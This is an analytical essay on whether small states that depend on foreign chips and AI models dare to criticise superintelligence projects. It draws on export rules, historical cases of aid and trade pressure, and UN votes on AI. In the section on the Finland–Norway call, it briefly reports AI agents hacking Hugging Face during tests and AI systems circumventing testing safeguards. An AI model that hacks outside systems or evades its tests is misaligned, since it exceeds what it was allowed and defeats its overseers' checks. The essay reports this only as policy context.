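Four of the five countries newly subject to chip export licensing support the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are full members, Brazil has signed but not ratified, and Singapore has stayed out. A reader could conclude that Washington restricts countries' access to chips when they defy it on nuclear weapons.

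The overlap is weak evidence for that. Since 101 of the world's 197 states have signed or joined the treaty, five countries picked at random would include at least four supporters about one time in five. Even that understates the odds, because America's closest allies are unlikely to appear on a list of diversion risks, and most of them are under its nuclear umbrella and stay out of the treaty. If we leave out the 44 states that have nuclear weapons or are under an ally's nuclear umbrella, about 65% of the rest support the treaty, and five picked at random would include at least four supporters about two times in five.

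Individual countries also fit the theory badly. Singapore needs licences although it never joined the ban treaty, while Ireland and New Zealand, which are members, were among the 18 favoured allies in 2025. Most of the treaty's other members are not on the new list. Some, such as Laos and Mongolia, do need licences because they are in the restored country groups, but the bureau had put them there for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

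Data centres are a better explanation. The four Southeast Asian countries have fast-growing data centre industries and close business ties with China, and Brazil has been trying to attract data centres too. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Megaspeed had reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. That is a much more obvious reason to watch Southeast Asia than a 2017 vote on nuclear weapons.

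### Would a government feel free to speak?

A small state could plausibly read these rules as aimed at diversion, in which case it can say what it likes about frontier AI projects as long as it keeps chips away from forbidden users. It could also plausibly conclude that officials have so much discretion that it is safer not to offend them.

The published criteria support the first reading, which also fits the treatment of Ireland and New Zealand and the open protests of 2025. A foreign ministry would not break an American chip rule by giving a speech against superintelligence.

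The second reading depends on what officials could do rather than what they have said they will do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that can disappear "without regard to alliances", and access to chips is only somewhat more secure. Political officials also take a close interest in chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, though the Commerce Department issued it. Because Washington decided to allow H200 sales to China, the main target of its controls, other governments may also suspect that a country's general relationship with the White House matters more than its record on smuggling.

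Singapore's response to its listing gives some idea of how a dependent government behaves when it has a grievance. Its statement, quoted in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), stressed the rule of law and said that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with it to break other countries' laws. *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that two ministries then said they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and American officials. Singapore did not publicly complain that the listing was unfair, although *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) warned that the crackdown could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data centre boom.

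CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology. A Singaporean official could reasonably conclude that tact had worked. Singapore is usually careful in public, and open criticism would probably have hurt its attempt to negotiate better terms, so we can't tell from its restraint over chip licences whether it would otherwise have criticised superintelligence.

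The discretion probably matters most to states that often need licences or want to host large data centres. Singapore, Laos, Bahrain and Qatar all have orders that an official could delay without explaining why. Estonia and Fiji have much less to fear from chip rules in particular. The commerce secretary could add either to the list, but he would have to present the decision as a response to diversion, which would be hard to believe of a country that buys few advanced chips.

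## Has dependence silenced small states on other issues?

Singapore's tact over chip licences is a single case, and we can't know whether it would have been less tactful if it made its own chips. Other disputes are better evidence of the effect of dependence, because many governments have had to decide whether to offend a country that gave them aid, bought their exports or sold them weapons. Dependence has generally made states a little more agreeable and has sometimes made them avoid a subject for years, but it has seldom silenced them completely. Governments seem to have given in fastest when they had no other customers or suppliers to turn to.

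### American aid and votes at the United Nations

In December 2017 the UN General Assembly was about to vote on a resolution rejecting America's recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. President Trump complained about countries that took American money and then voted against the United States. "Let them vote against us; we'll save a lot," he said, as quoted by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The next day the resolution passed by 128 votes to nine, with 35 abstentions and 21 states not voting. The seven countries that sided with the United States and Israel included the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau, the three island states under American protection. The United States did not then make a general cut in aid to the 128 states that voted for the resolution.

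Two-thirds of the UN's members voted for a critical resolution despite an open threat from the world's largest donor, although the threat may have influenced some of the 56 that abstained or stayed away.

Most governments already had firm views on Jerusalem, so that vote is a poor guide to how much aid matters in general. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes*, used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 to calculate how often each country took the same position as the United States each year, counting abstentions and absences as positions. They also had to account for the possibility that Washington simply gave more aid to countries that already agreed with it. To isolate the part of American aid that had nothing to do with politics, they used aid from the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which have a reputation for giving on humanitarian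 grounds.

After this correction, American aid that was not earmarked for particular projects still made governments vote with the United States more often. General budget support, which a government can spend largely as it likes, had the clearest effect. Neither American aid for specific projects nor aid from the other G7 countries had a detectable effect.

The effect was small. In the final version of the study, published in 2008, a 1% increase in aid without earmarks raised agreement with the United States by about 0.03%. On that estimate, doubling the aid would raise a country's agreement from 30% of votes to about 31%. On votes the State Department marked as important, budget support and grants with no restrictions on where to spend them had more than twice as much effect. The four humanitarian donors' aid predicted American aid rather weakly, so all these estimates are less certain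 than they look.

Later researchers have disagreed about how aid influences votes. In 2015 David Carter and Randall Stone modelled each important vote as a two-step game in which the recipient votes and the United States then decides whether to cut its aid as punishment or increase it as a reward. They concluded that democracies are more opposed to American positions than autocracies are, but vote with the United States more often because American threats and promises to them are more believable. Chiou, Hug and Høyland (2020), in *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly*, reran the analysis with a less restrictive model and found that some of the main results, including the one about democracies, probably came from the original model's assumptions. Their paper is a preliminary draft, so the question remains open.

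Chiou and colleagues also noticed that governments often voted against the United States and then received more aid. They cite a 2018 study by Woo and Chung, which found that after the Cold War, countries that drifted away from American positions tended to get more aid, presumably to win them back. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank that wants aid to depend on votes, complains that Washington has hardly considered UN votes in giving aid since the repeal of a legal provision on the subject in 1990. This evidence is mildly encouraging for a small state that wants to criticise frontier AI projects, since its supplier might respond with a better offer.

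### Trade with China and visits from the Dalai Lama

China's influence over other countries' votes is more likely to come from trade. Kreps and Flores-Macías (2013) studied African and Latin American countries between 1992 and 2006 and found that those trading more with China moved closer to its foreign policy positions. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises academic research, introduces the study with the example of Costa Rica, which got a $100 million football stadium after choosing to trade with China. Costa Rica had also switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing in 2007. The stadium was a reward, so even if trade does change votes, fear may not be the reason.

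Beijing warns governments that meeting the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, will damage trade. In *Paying a visit*, Fuchs and Klann (2013) tested whether it carries out these threats. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors, to study 159 countries' exports to China from 1991 to 2008. Countries whose top leaders received the Dalai Lama exported less than the model predicted, but only from 2002 onwards, when Hu Jintao led China. In a 2010 draft, they estimated the loss at roughly 8% to 17%, depending on the method. The loss was mostly in machinery and transport equipment, and it had disappeared by the second year after the meeting.

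Mongolia, with about three million people, could not absorb Chinese retaliation for a Dalai Lama visit as easily as a rich country with many customers could. It lies between China and Russia, and when it let him visit in November 2016, it sold about four-fifths of its exports to China and had almost nowhere else to sell its coal and copper. Beijing postponed talks on a large loan, and officials at a Chinese border crossing began charging extra fees on Mongolian goods. A month later, Mongolia's foreign minister said that the Dalai Lama would not be coming again while his government was in office. This is the clearest case here of a small state giving way after being punished.

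### New Zealand's ports and butter

New Zealand had just over three million people and relied on the United States for its defence when a new Labour government decided to keep nuclear weapons out of its ports. In February 1985 it turned away the USS *Buchanan*, a destroyer, because the US government would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut back the intelligence it shared. In August 1986 it suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, their alliance with Australia. Some members of Congress also wanted trade sanctions, but the Reagan administration imposed none.

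Washington punished New Zealand but did not silence it. Parliament made the anti-nuclear policy law in 1987, and the main opposition party accepted it in 1990. No American warship visited again until November 2016. New Zealand could live with a weaker alliance because no country was threatening to invade it. Its exporters also never had to replace their American customers. Sweden, with Russia nearby, had more to fear when Washington warned it about the nuclear ban treaty.

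France did use trade to put pressure on New Zealand. In July 1985 its secret agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. The ship had been about to sail to protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. A New Zealand court sentenced two of the agents to ten years in prison. France wanted them back, and in early 1986 it began to obstruct some imports from New Zealand, including lamb brains. New Zealand could bear the loss of lamb brain sales, but it was much more worried about butter, because France could use its vote in the European Community to keep New Zealand's butter out of Britain, and most other rich countries protected their own dairy farmers.

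In July 1986, after the UN secretary-general had mediated, New Zealand agreed to hand over the two agents, and France apologised, paid $7 million and promised not to oppose New Zealand's butter exports. The agents were supposed to spend three years on a French military base in the Pacific, but both were back in France within two years.

France got its agents back, but New Zealand kept opposing the tests. When France resumed testing in 1995, New Zealand went back to the International Court of Justice to try to stop it. Trade pressure seems to work better when the stronger country wants a specific concession that a government can make, as when Canada dropped its digital tax, than when it wants a whole country to give up an opinion, especially a popular one.

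### Norway after the Nobel Peace Prize

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government does not control its decisions. China blamed the government anyway. It froze high-level contacts, broke off talks on a trade agreement and tightened its inspections of Norwegian salmon. Norway's share of China's fresh salmon imports fell from about nine-tenths before the prize to less than a third by 2013.

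This cost Norway less than the figures suggest. Some of the salmon reached Chinese buyers through Vietnam and Hong Kong, and customers in Europe and elsewhere bought much of the rest. Norway's total exports to China kept growing, although they might have grown faster without the quarrel.

Norwegian ministers nevertheless became much more careful. In May 2014 they declined to meet the Dalai Lama when he came to Oslo for the 25th anniversary of his own Nobel Prize. In December 2016 Norway and China restored normal relations with a joint statement, in which Norway promised that it would "not support actions that undermine" China's core interests. When Liu was dying in Chinese custody the following summer, the prime minister, Erna Solberg, avoided criticising Beijing in public.

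The caution lasted about five years and was never complete. In 2019 Norway signed a joint letter to the UN about China's treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang. *The West Versus Beijing* (Hendrix and Noland 2023) lists Norway and New Zealand among the 26 states that asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate the subject in October 2022.

Norway has a large oil fund and could easily afford to lose some salmon sales. Its ministers may have cared more about restoring contact with Chinese officials and the gains from a future trade agreement. If so, Norway grew quiet to secure benefits it did not yet have, and small states that mainly hope to benefit from AI later might do the same.

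### The vote on Xinjiang

On 6 October 2022, the 47-member Human Rights Council voted on a motion that asked only for a debate on a UN report, which had found that China's abuses in Xinjiang might be crimes against humanity. DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* called this one of the least intrusive forms of criticism available. Gruffydd-Jones points out in *Why non-western voices are key to addressing human rights violations in China* that Beijing still fought hard against the motion. It failed, with 17 votes for, 19 against and 11 abstentions.

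Many commentators attributed the result to Chinese loans and trade. A Western diplomat quoted by DW said the vote was a "genuinely difficult call" for some members because of their economic ties with China. Hendrix and Noland tested this explanation against others. They took 14 characteristics of each country, such as its level of democracy and its debt to China, and fitted a statistical model for every combination of them, 16,384 in all. They then gave more weight to the models that fitted best and calculated how likely each characteristic was to belong in a good explanation of the vote.

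| Characteristic of the country | Probability that it belongs in the explanation |
|---|---|
| Arms received from China, 2012–2022 | 99% |
| Level of liberal democracy | 91% |
| NATO membership | 56% |
| Share of exports going to China | 37% |
| Membership of China's Belt and Road Initiative | 29% |
| Share of exports going to the United States | 12% |
| Debt to China relative to GDP | 8% |
| Arms received from the United States | 8% |

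Debt to China barely predicted how members voted, and trade with China was a doubtful predictor, but Chinese arms were a very good one. Of the 16 members that had received Chinese arms in the previous decade, 13 voted against the debate and three abstained. The researchers estimated that a country with no Chinese arms had a 21% chance of voting no, while one that had received as many as Bolivia had a 57% chance.

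The arms may not have caused the votes. China tends to arm less democratic governments, which often dislike human rights investigations anyway, and Hendrix and Noland know of no public evidence of a bargain. They analysed one vote by 46 countries, so they could also easily have missed a modest effect of trade. Their data on debt ended in 2017.

Small states were no less likely than large ones to vote for the debate. Of the fourteen council members with clearly fewer than ten million people, six voted for it, five voted against it and three abstained. But all six that voted for it had some protection from China. Finland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Montenegro are European countries with close ties to richer neighbours. Paraguay and the Marshall Islands recognised Taiwan, so they had no diplomatic relations with Beijing to lose. No small state in Africa or Asia voted for the debate.

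Beijing does not seem to have held the vote against every country that backed the debate. Honduras, which has slightly over ten million people, voted for the debate while it still recognised Taiwan. Five months later it switched recognition to China, which welcomed the move.

### What votes leave out

Voting records can miss much of this silence because they cover only subjects that somebody has dared to raise. The Human Rights Council voted on Xinjiang in 2022, 16 years after it was founded, and according to DW that was the first time anyone had raised China's human rights record in the council. Voting data from before 2022 would show no sign of fear, since there was no vote for a frightened government to avoid. The same could happen with AI. If no state proposes a resolution against superintelligence projects, there will be no list of countries that refused to support it.

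Governments can also avoid a vote without announcing it. Between 1990 and 2021, an average of about six states missed each recorded vote in the General Assembly although they cast other votes the same day. Some delegates had no doubt just left the room. But countries that were not American allies were more likely to be absent when the State Department considered a vote important. Until 2022, the department left absences out of its score of how often each country agreed with the United States, so a government could improve its score by staying away.

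A government may change its stated position even after a recorded vote. Since the mid-1950s, states have been able to tell the UN after a General Assembly vote that they had meant to vote differently (Heraty and Kilby, *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*). Ukraine did something similar when it abstained in the Xinjiang vote and then declared its support for the debate. Human Rights Watch (2022) counted this as narrowing the result to 19 against 18. Ukraine was at war with Russia and probably did not want to antagonise China, but it evidently did not want to abandon its Western supporters either.

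Support for a cause can also shrink over several years of votes. According to Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026), 141 states voted for pro-Ukrainian resolutions just after Russia's full-scale invasion, but only 79 did in December 2025. Some governments may have been concerned about trade with Russia. However, the wording of the resolutions also changed, and in February 2025 the United States voted against one that Ukraine had proposed. A government that stopped supporting Ukraine could have been concerned about its relations with Russia or the United States, or could have lost interest.

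Votes can also make silence look more common than it is, because many governments that side with a powerful country agree with it. Eritrea voted against holding the Xinjiang debate, but its government has faced UN investigations itself and would probably have voted the same way without help from China. In the data that Carter and Stone used, democracies supported the United States on 41% of important votes, while other states did so on 29%. Shared values or pressure could explain that gap. Likewise, a small state that votes against a resolution on superintelligence may just be enthusiastic about AI.

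Researchers can learn more from what governments say than from how they vote, because statements vary in harshness. Every few years the UN reviews each member's human rights record, and other members recommend improvements. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten examined more than 40,000 of these recommendations. They found that states made milder ones to their strategic partners, such as allies and countries they traded arms with, so a government can hold back its harshest criticism of a partner without staying completely silent.

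They also found that governments were more likely to accept criticism from a partner than similar criticism from a state with weaker ties to them. An American or Chinese official can easily dismiss complaints about AI from the rival country. Complaints from a small state that is a loyal cloud customer might be harder to dismiss, although such a state usually has less to offer in return than a strategic partner.

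### From aid and exports to AI

Most of this evidence concerns countries that stood to lose aid or export income. With AI, a small state would mainly fear losing something it buys. An exporter can look for other customers, as Norway's salmon farmers did, but a state that lost access to AI would have to find another seller, which would be difficult after a campaign that offended both supplier states. In that respect, many small states would be closer to Mongolia than to Norway.

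The best-known case of governments giving way to protect an import came during the Arab oil embargo of 1973. That October, Arab producers cut output and stopped shipping oil to the United States and the Netherlands because both countries supported Israel. On 6 November the nine members of the European Community issued a joint statement calling on Israel to end its occupation of the territory it took in 1967. Later that month Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, also called for a withdrawal and said it might have to reconsider its policy towards Israel. The producers then eased the cuts for Japan and most of the Europeans. These countries were much richer and more powerful than Fiji or Laos, and they changed their public position within weeks.

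The Netherlands coped with the embargo better than people expected because oil companies sent it oil from other producers. One country's oil can usually replace another's. AI models are less interchangeable, at least for a government that wants the newest one to defend its networks.

The Xinjiang vote also gives some reason to worry about imports, since buying Chinese weapons predicted countries' votes much better than selling to China did. An army that buys another country's weapons needs spare parts and training from the same seller for years. A health service built around one company's model could become similarly dependent on that company, but few small states have such a service.

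For now, losing access to AI would also be much less urgent than losing oil. Without oil, factories and lorries stop within weeks, whereas a small state without the newest models would mostly lose expected growth. Norway's caution suggests that governments will sometimes keep quiet for the sake of future gains, but Norway became cautious after it had been punished. None of the cases here shows a small state giving up a cause merely because it hoped to become richer.

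It is also unclear how long a penalty would hurt. The fall in exports after a meeting with the Dalai Lama was over by the second year, but AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. A country cut off for two years might miss new ways of finding security flaws or treating patients. But once its supplier restored access, it could start using the latest model the same day, without working through the ones it had missed.

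## What have small states said and voted on AI so far?

Governments now have a record on AI itself, which is more direct evidence than the cases of aid, salmon and oil. Small states have repeatedly voted against the United States on AI, and in September 2026 Finland and Norway led about twenty governments in calling for mandatory tests of frontier models. But no government appears to have called for a ban or even a pause on superintelligence. Small states mostly ask for a bigger share of AI. Fear of their suppliers could explain why they don't condemn the frontier projects, but other explanations fit the record at least as well.

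### Votes on weapons

The UN General Assembly has voted most regularly on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Austria, with about nine million people, has led a modest yearly resolution on them since 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the 2025 version called on governments already discussing these weapons to finish drafting the elements of an agreement so that they could negotiate one later.

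The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, but overall support fell only slightly, which suggests that small states were not following Washington. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 161 states voted yes in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and 156 did so a year later. One of the lost votes was that of the United States. In autumn 2026 support rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

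UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to six. The other 29 members voted no, abstained or did not vote. Even if all 29 belonged to the Forum of Small States, at least 79 of the forum's 108 members must have voted for the resolution, against Washington.

China's position is less clear. It abstained on the first resolution in 2023. It says it favours a ban on using autonomous weapons, but defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real ones.

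In 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI that it had supported the year before. The committee still approved it by 166 votes to five, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which demanded human control, received less support. The United Nations records that nine states voted against it, including Britain, France, Russia and the United States, but not China.

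| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| Military AI, committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |
| Members of the scientific panel, full Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Against |
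| Russian draft on AI governance, committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | Against |

A resolution on how a few nuclear powers run their arsenals got about fifty fewer votes in favor. Many of the 44 countries that abstained were probably allies that rely on those arsenals. A resolution aimed at particular frontier projects might lose votes in the same way.

The weapons votes also took little courage, since few small states hope to get rich from autonomous weapons. A large majority does not bind anyone. At talks in November 2026, American and Russian opposition led to a weak agreement that left open whether any future rules would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

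### A panel and a dialogue

In a resolution adopted without a vote in August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI, a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, with at most two from the same country or employer (UN General Assembly, 2025). Small states did much of the work. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution, and El Salvador and Estonia became co-chairs of the dialogue.

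The United States let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. It lost by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay on its side. Ukraine abstained, and said it had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated. China and many American allies voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Chinese delegate wanted the panel to treat helping countries build up their own capacity as a "core issue".

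Several small states that rely on American technology supported the panel in that meeting. El Salvador's delegate welcomed the appointments on behalf of her country and Estonia. Three months earlier, El Salvador had promised to cooperate with the United States on export controls, and Estonia was putting ChatGPT into its upper secondary schools. Cyprus expressed support on behalf of the European Union, including Malta, and a group of other countries that included Switzerland, Montenegro and even Israel. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

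This was open disagreement about AI with a supplier state that had made its displeasure clear. But the panel only reviews evidence and cannot stop a company from training a model. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Some may have stayed away to avoid offending Washington, and others may have had nobody free to attend.

### Asking for a share

The UN General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 of the 194 delegations in the September 2026 general debate had raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Rahman said leaders saw great potential in AI for public services, science and development, and also pointed out risks. He concluded that AI governance must attend to developing countries' needs and "prevent a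 new divide".

Two months later, a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI in development by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said AI must not become a monopoly of chosen states or companies, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. No other recent UN text on AI has come with such a direct attack on the leading suppliers.

The reasons delegations gave had little to do with the danger of advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay voted no, as the United States did. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft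 prejudged a separate UN process, and New Zealand joined Canada and Australia in raising mainly procedural objections. A small state may therefore vote with Washington on AI only because it dislikes the text or the country that wrote it.

The AI Playbook for Small States, which Singapore and Rwanda presented at a UN summit in September 2024, has a similar emphasis. Yew and colleagues read it as a new idea of sovereignty, in which small countries gain control over AI by pooling their demand and talent with others. The playbook is weak evidence that small governments are unworried about frontier projects, because the agency that compiled it exists partly to promote technology and because the playbook predates the incidents that alarmed many governments in 2026.

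Larger countries have shown the same caution about regulating developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It looked for provisions on severe-risk assessment, model testing, prohibitions and serious-incident reporting. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to test their models. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities.

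A law against misusing AI leaves a frontier project free to continue. Dependence may be why these governments prefer such laws, but Schwab and colleagues offer a simpler reason: the governments cannot license or tax companies based elsewhere. They also note that many governments care more about getting a fair share of AI's benefits than about its risks. Kenya and Nigeria, two of the poorer countries in the survey, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers of any country surveyed. That is hard to explain if poorer countries are the most afraid of their AI suppliers.

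### The call led by Finland and Norway

During tests by OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. On 21 September the UN's new scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre reported in *Statement* (2026). According to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), the panel considered the chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm slight but real.

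The same day, Finland and Norway, each with fewer than six million people, published a joint appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries, including Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia, supported it at its launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters by the next day. The signatories asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

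This is the best evidence so far against the idea that dependence stops small states from speaking out. Iceland and Estonia have both tried American models in their schools, yet both governments asked for binding limits on the companies that make them. They asked three months after the US government had shown that it could cut off foreigners' access overnight, and no signatory is known to have been punished since.

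However, the leaders chose their words carefully. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens by praising AI's potential to improve lives, then warns of serious risks "if not appropriately managed". It mentions "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards" without saying whose systems they were, much as states at the nuclear ban treaty's first meeting condemned all nuclear threats without naming Russia. The call treats frontier AI as something to manage, which falls well short of stigmatizing it.

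President Trump addressed the General Assembly the next day and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The day after that, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, where Denmark and Latvia held seats. The companies called for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. So a small state that asks for such tests agrees with its AI providers, even if it annoys the US government.

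By November, Finland had joined governments, researchers and large AI companies in Paris in a pledge to check whether the strongest models have dangerous abilities and to alert one another when something goes seriously wrong, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Their declaration, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), describes a common responsibility for building advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all".

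### Two appeals without governments

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its signatories included Nobel laureates, former heads of state and dozens of organisations, but apparently no government. The deadline is only weeks away, and governments do not seem close to such an agreement.

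A month later, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, but again none seems to have come from a government. Some of its supporters already use stigmatizing language. In Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the American evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". No sitting president or foreign minister is known to have condemned it so strongly on a country's behalf.

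Politicians without executive power speak more freely. Former presidents and prime ministers signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), an appeal for urgent management of AI rather than a ban. In Britain, a member of the House of Lords urged his government to lead a pause on the most advanced models (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). Retired leaders are blunter about most subjects because nobody expects them to carry out what they recommend, though ministers in office may hold similar views and be afraid to say so.

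### Why has no small state asked for a ban?

The careful wording in September is some evidence that small states fear their suppliers. But that fear does not explain why they vote against Washington on AI so readily, or why Estonia and Iceland signed the call at all. If fear were the main cause of their caution, Singapore, Bahrain and other states that need American chip licences would criticise frontier projects less than similar states that don't need them, and drafts would become milder after American officials saw them.

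Some governments may stay quiet for tactical reasons rather than out of fear. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that countries caught between the United States and China put off commitments to keep access to both countries' technology. Singapore, one of Tran's three cases, also wants to be a trusted go-between, and RSIS credits it with the Singapore Consensus, an international agreement among researchers about priorities for AI safety. If Singapore condemned one side, it would find it hard to bring both together again. This motive would be hard to distinguish from fear, except that we would expect a go-between to avoid taking sides even in disputes where nobody could punish it.

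There is more evidence for hope of growth than for fear as the reason small states have shown little interest in a ban. That hope appears in the playbook, the general debate and the arguments over the Russian draft. But it explains the lack of interest only if governments believe that useful AI and superintelligence can't be separated. Offering them a text that protected useful AI but condemned superintelligence would help show whether they believe this.

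Until this year, doubt about the danger was probably a major reason small states didn't campaign against frontier AI projects. Finland and Norway made their call only two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when they were about as dependent on American AI as before. We would expect that timing if governments were waiting for evidence. Others may still be waiting, since a panel that describes the chance of catastrophe as slight gives a cautious minister a reason to do nothing. If doubt is the main obstacle, further incidents should lead more states to object, including heavily dependent ones.

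A shortage of diplomats and money is a real problem for the smallest states. At the meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly also noted that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough of its UN debts to avoid the rule that takes away a member's vote. But these states still help to produce more than 150 votes for the autonomous weapons resolution every year. They can evidently support a text that somebody else has written, so a lack of staff would better explain why they don't start a campaign than why they wouldn't join one.

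Small states have so far had no such text to support. The campaign against autonomous weapons has Austria's backing, a yearly resolution and a coalition of groups that counts the votes, while the campaign against superintelligence has open letters for individuals to sign. Some people in small states also doubt that their countries should be the ones to start. NUS's *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026), a Singaporean commentary, argues that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how they adopt AI, because the debate about a pause is "not ours to drive". The commentary appeared ten days after Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

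A draft resolution against superintelligence projects would help distinguish between these explanations better than more speeches about AI in general. If the main obstacle is the lack of a campaign, dozens of small states would probably sponsor the draft within weeks, as twenty countries backed the September call at its launch. If small states are afraid, the least dependent would probably sign first and the others would wait for more states to join. Governments that are enthusiastic about AI would vote no and explain why, while frightened governments would be more likely to miss the vote.

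## Can a state condemn superintelligence projects and keep the AI it uses?

Diplomats could write a reasonably clear resolution that condemned building superintelligence but not ordinary AI. If other governments accepted the distinction, Estonia could denounce the projects and keep ChatGPT in its schools, and dependence on foreign AI would be a much weaker obstacle to campaigning. But the distinction protects small states' access to the AI they already use much better than their access to the AI they hope to use later, and a supplier state that dislikes the campaign can ignore the distinction.

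### The case for separating them

Most supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had none to give up, and its preamble protects peaceful nuclear energy, which many of them wanted. Campaigners can similarly point out that no small state is building superintelligence, and that a ministry doesn't need it to translate documents or read X-rays.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) offer some theoretical support for this view in *The Manhattan Trap*, which examines whether the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence. They borrow a test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. By this test, arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not built into the whole economy and the armed forces. Otherwise inspectors have to look so closely that they learn other secrets.

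Katzke and Futerman concede that general-purpose AI fails this test, so a treaty covering all AI would probably fail too. They think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can spot, and because no economy depends on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

This second reason holds for finished superintelligence but much less for the work that leads to it. Katzke and Futerman were answering calls for a government programme like the Manhattan Project, which had nothing to sell. Today's frontier projects belong to companies that sell each new model to schools and hospitals while they train the next. The first reason is stronger, although Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

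### Where the draft agreement draws the line

The most detailed attempt to separate superintelligence projects from the AI already in use comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop developers from training much stronger models but let people keep using the ones they have.

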